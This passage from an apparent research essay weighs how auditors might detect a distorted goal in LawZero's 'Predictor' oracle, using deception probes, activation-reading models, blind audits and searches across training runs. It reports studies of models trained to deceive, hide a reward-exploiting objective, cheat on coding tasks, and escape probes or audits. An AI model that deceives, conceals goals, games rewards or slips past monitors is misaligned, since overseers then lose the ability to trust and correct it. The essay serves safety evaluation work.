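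This shows that a network can output a false answer while encoding the correct one, and that outsiders can sometimes retrieve the correct one. But the researchers had added a simple quirk to models that had already learned the answers. LawZero's Predictor would be trained from scratch, so a distortion could develop along with its knowledge and leave no accurate version in an earlier layer.

Deception probes are meant to detect lying on any subject. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes partly on activations from a Llama model told to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, the main probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

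If the probe did as well on the oracle with ten lies, it would catch nine or ten of them. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms on the honest answers, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real. Reducing 100,000 answers to about 1,000 is useful if somebody can investigate those 1,000. *MechELK* (2026) reports 34% fewer false positives than direct probing when researchers also check whether the feature they found affects the model's output. A similar reduction here would leave about 660 false alarms.

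These probes might not work on a Predictor. Researchers can tell a chatbot to lie and record what changes, but they can't do that with a Predictor. They would probably have to train a Predictor to be dishonest for comparison, and a hidden goal that arose by accident might look quite different inside the network. A Predictor also has to represent deception to forecast what fraudsters will do, so a probe that reacts to the topic of lying would raise an alarm whenever somebody asked about fraud.

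### Training one model to read another

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. An auditor doesn't have to design a new probe to ask, for example, whether the other model is pursuing a goal. The trained models could recover facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning had put into the other model, even when its input text gave no hint of them. On four auditing tasks, the best of the trained models equalled or beat other methods that read activations, and on three of the tasks they equalled or beat every method tested.

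It is hard to know when to believe the description. A describing model is trained on activations whose contents researchers already know, so it could learn to give the explanation that people would expect. It might also base its description on just the subject of the text. Given activations from a Predictor that is assessing a bank, it could output "the system is estimating the risk of a run" whether or not the Predictor is also deliberately skewing its estimate. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge therefore recurs in the describing model.

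It would be useful to change the activations and check whether the description changes accordingly. This could show that the describing model reads the activations, but not that it reads all of them. Its training questions cover concepts that people have words for, while the gap in LawZero's design involves beliefs that people may have no words for.

### Blind audits

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective to test whether auditors could discover it. They trained the model to believe that the reward models used in its training had certain biases, such as favouring recipes with chocolate in them, and to satisfy those biases. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was.

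Three of the four teams found the hidden goal. The fourth, which had access to neither the training data nor the model's internals, failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data. This makes the result less encouraging for an oracle, because the data in the experiment included documents describing the biases that the model exploited. If a goal arose by accident in the Predictor, there would be no such documents to find, and the auditors would have billions of records to search.

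Gurnee and colleagues later examined the same model with their word scores. At the start of its responses, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words on all three kinds of prompt they tried, including unrelated ones such as arithmetic questions. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. However, the researchers knew which words to look for, and an auditor who didn't would have to notice them among the many ordinary words at each layer.

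They also studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared when it began to answer ordinary coding requests. There was no signal on prompts unrelated to coding, so an audit confined to other subjects would have missed the problem. The words were already present after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. They may therefore partly reflect the text a model was trained on, and an honest Predictor will have been trained on a great deal of text about deception. Gurnee and colleagues also caution that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might not involve the reportable part of the network.

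A more basic obstacle to using this method on an oracle is that the method measures how activations affect the words a model might output, and the Predictor outputs only a number. Auditors could apply it to the Explainer, which produces words, but the distortion could be in the Predictor.

*AuditBench* (2026) extends this kind of experiment to 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties. An AI agent audits the models with different sets of tools. Some tools that revealed useful evidence on their own did little to help the agent reach the right conclusion. The agent did best with tools that only questioned the model, without examining its internals. Models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations.

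Comparable audits of a Predictor would need small Predictors with planted goals. LawZero could train some on toy problems where it can calculate P_n exactly, teach half of them to understate one kind of risk, and ask auditors to identify which ones understate it. The auditors' success rate would be the first direct evidence of how well these methods work on this design, though it would be stronger evidence about planted goals than about goals that arise by accident.

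### Searching among equally accurate Predictors

The remaining test examines the training process instead of one finished system. LawZero's safety argument requires dangerous Predictors to be rare among Predictors with similar training loss, and Bengio and colleagues suggest a way to challenge this:

1. Train many Predictors from different random starting weights.
2. Group them into narrow bands by training loss.
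3. Search each band for dangerous Predictors, especially the bands where training tends to end up.

They say that finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute the claim that such systems are rare. But to estimate how common they are, researchers have to count how often they appear in ordinary training runs. Almost anyone could produce dangerous Predictors by training for harm, and a deliberate search could find many of them even if they made up only a billionth of the band.

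If five of 100 ordinary runs produced a dangerous Predictor, the researchers could not tell from that count whether such systems had been common among networks with that loss from the start or whether training had favoured them. Either would be bad for LawZero, because the safety theorem assumes that both effects are small.

Finding no dangerous Predictors would prove much less. By the rule for accident-free trials, 300 clean runs would support an upper limit of about 1% on the share of runs that end in a dangerous Predictor. Supporting a limit of 200 in a million, as in the invented example for the theorem, would take about 15,000 clean runs. That might be possible with very small networks, but not with systems as large as today's leading models, and small networks may be too simple to develop hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues accept that searches can refute the claim but can't confirm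 it on their own. They mention that adding random noise to training, so that a network moves among others with similar loss, could explore a band with less computation. But the network may stay in one region and miss dangerous Predictors elsewhere.

The search also depends on recognising a dangerous Predictor. Researchers can measure danger with P_n in toy problems, but elsewhere they would have to rely on the explanations, probes and audits described above. If a Predictor's ten lies got past all of these, researchers would count it as safe.
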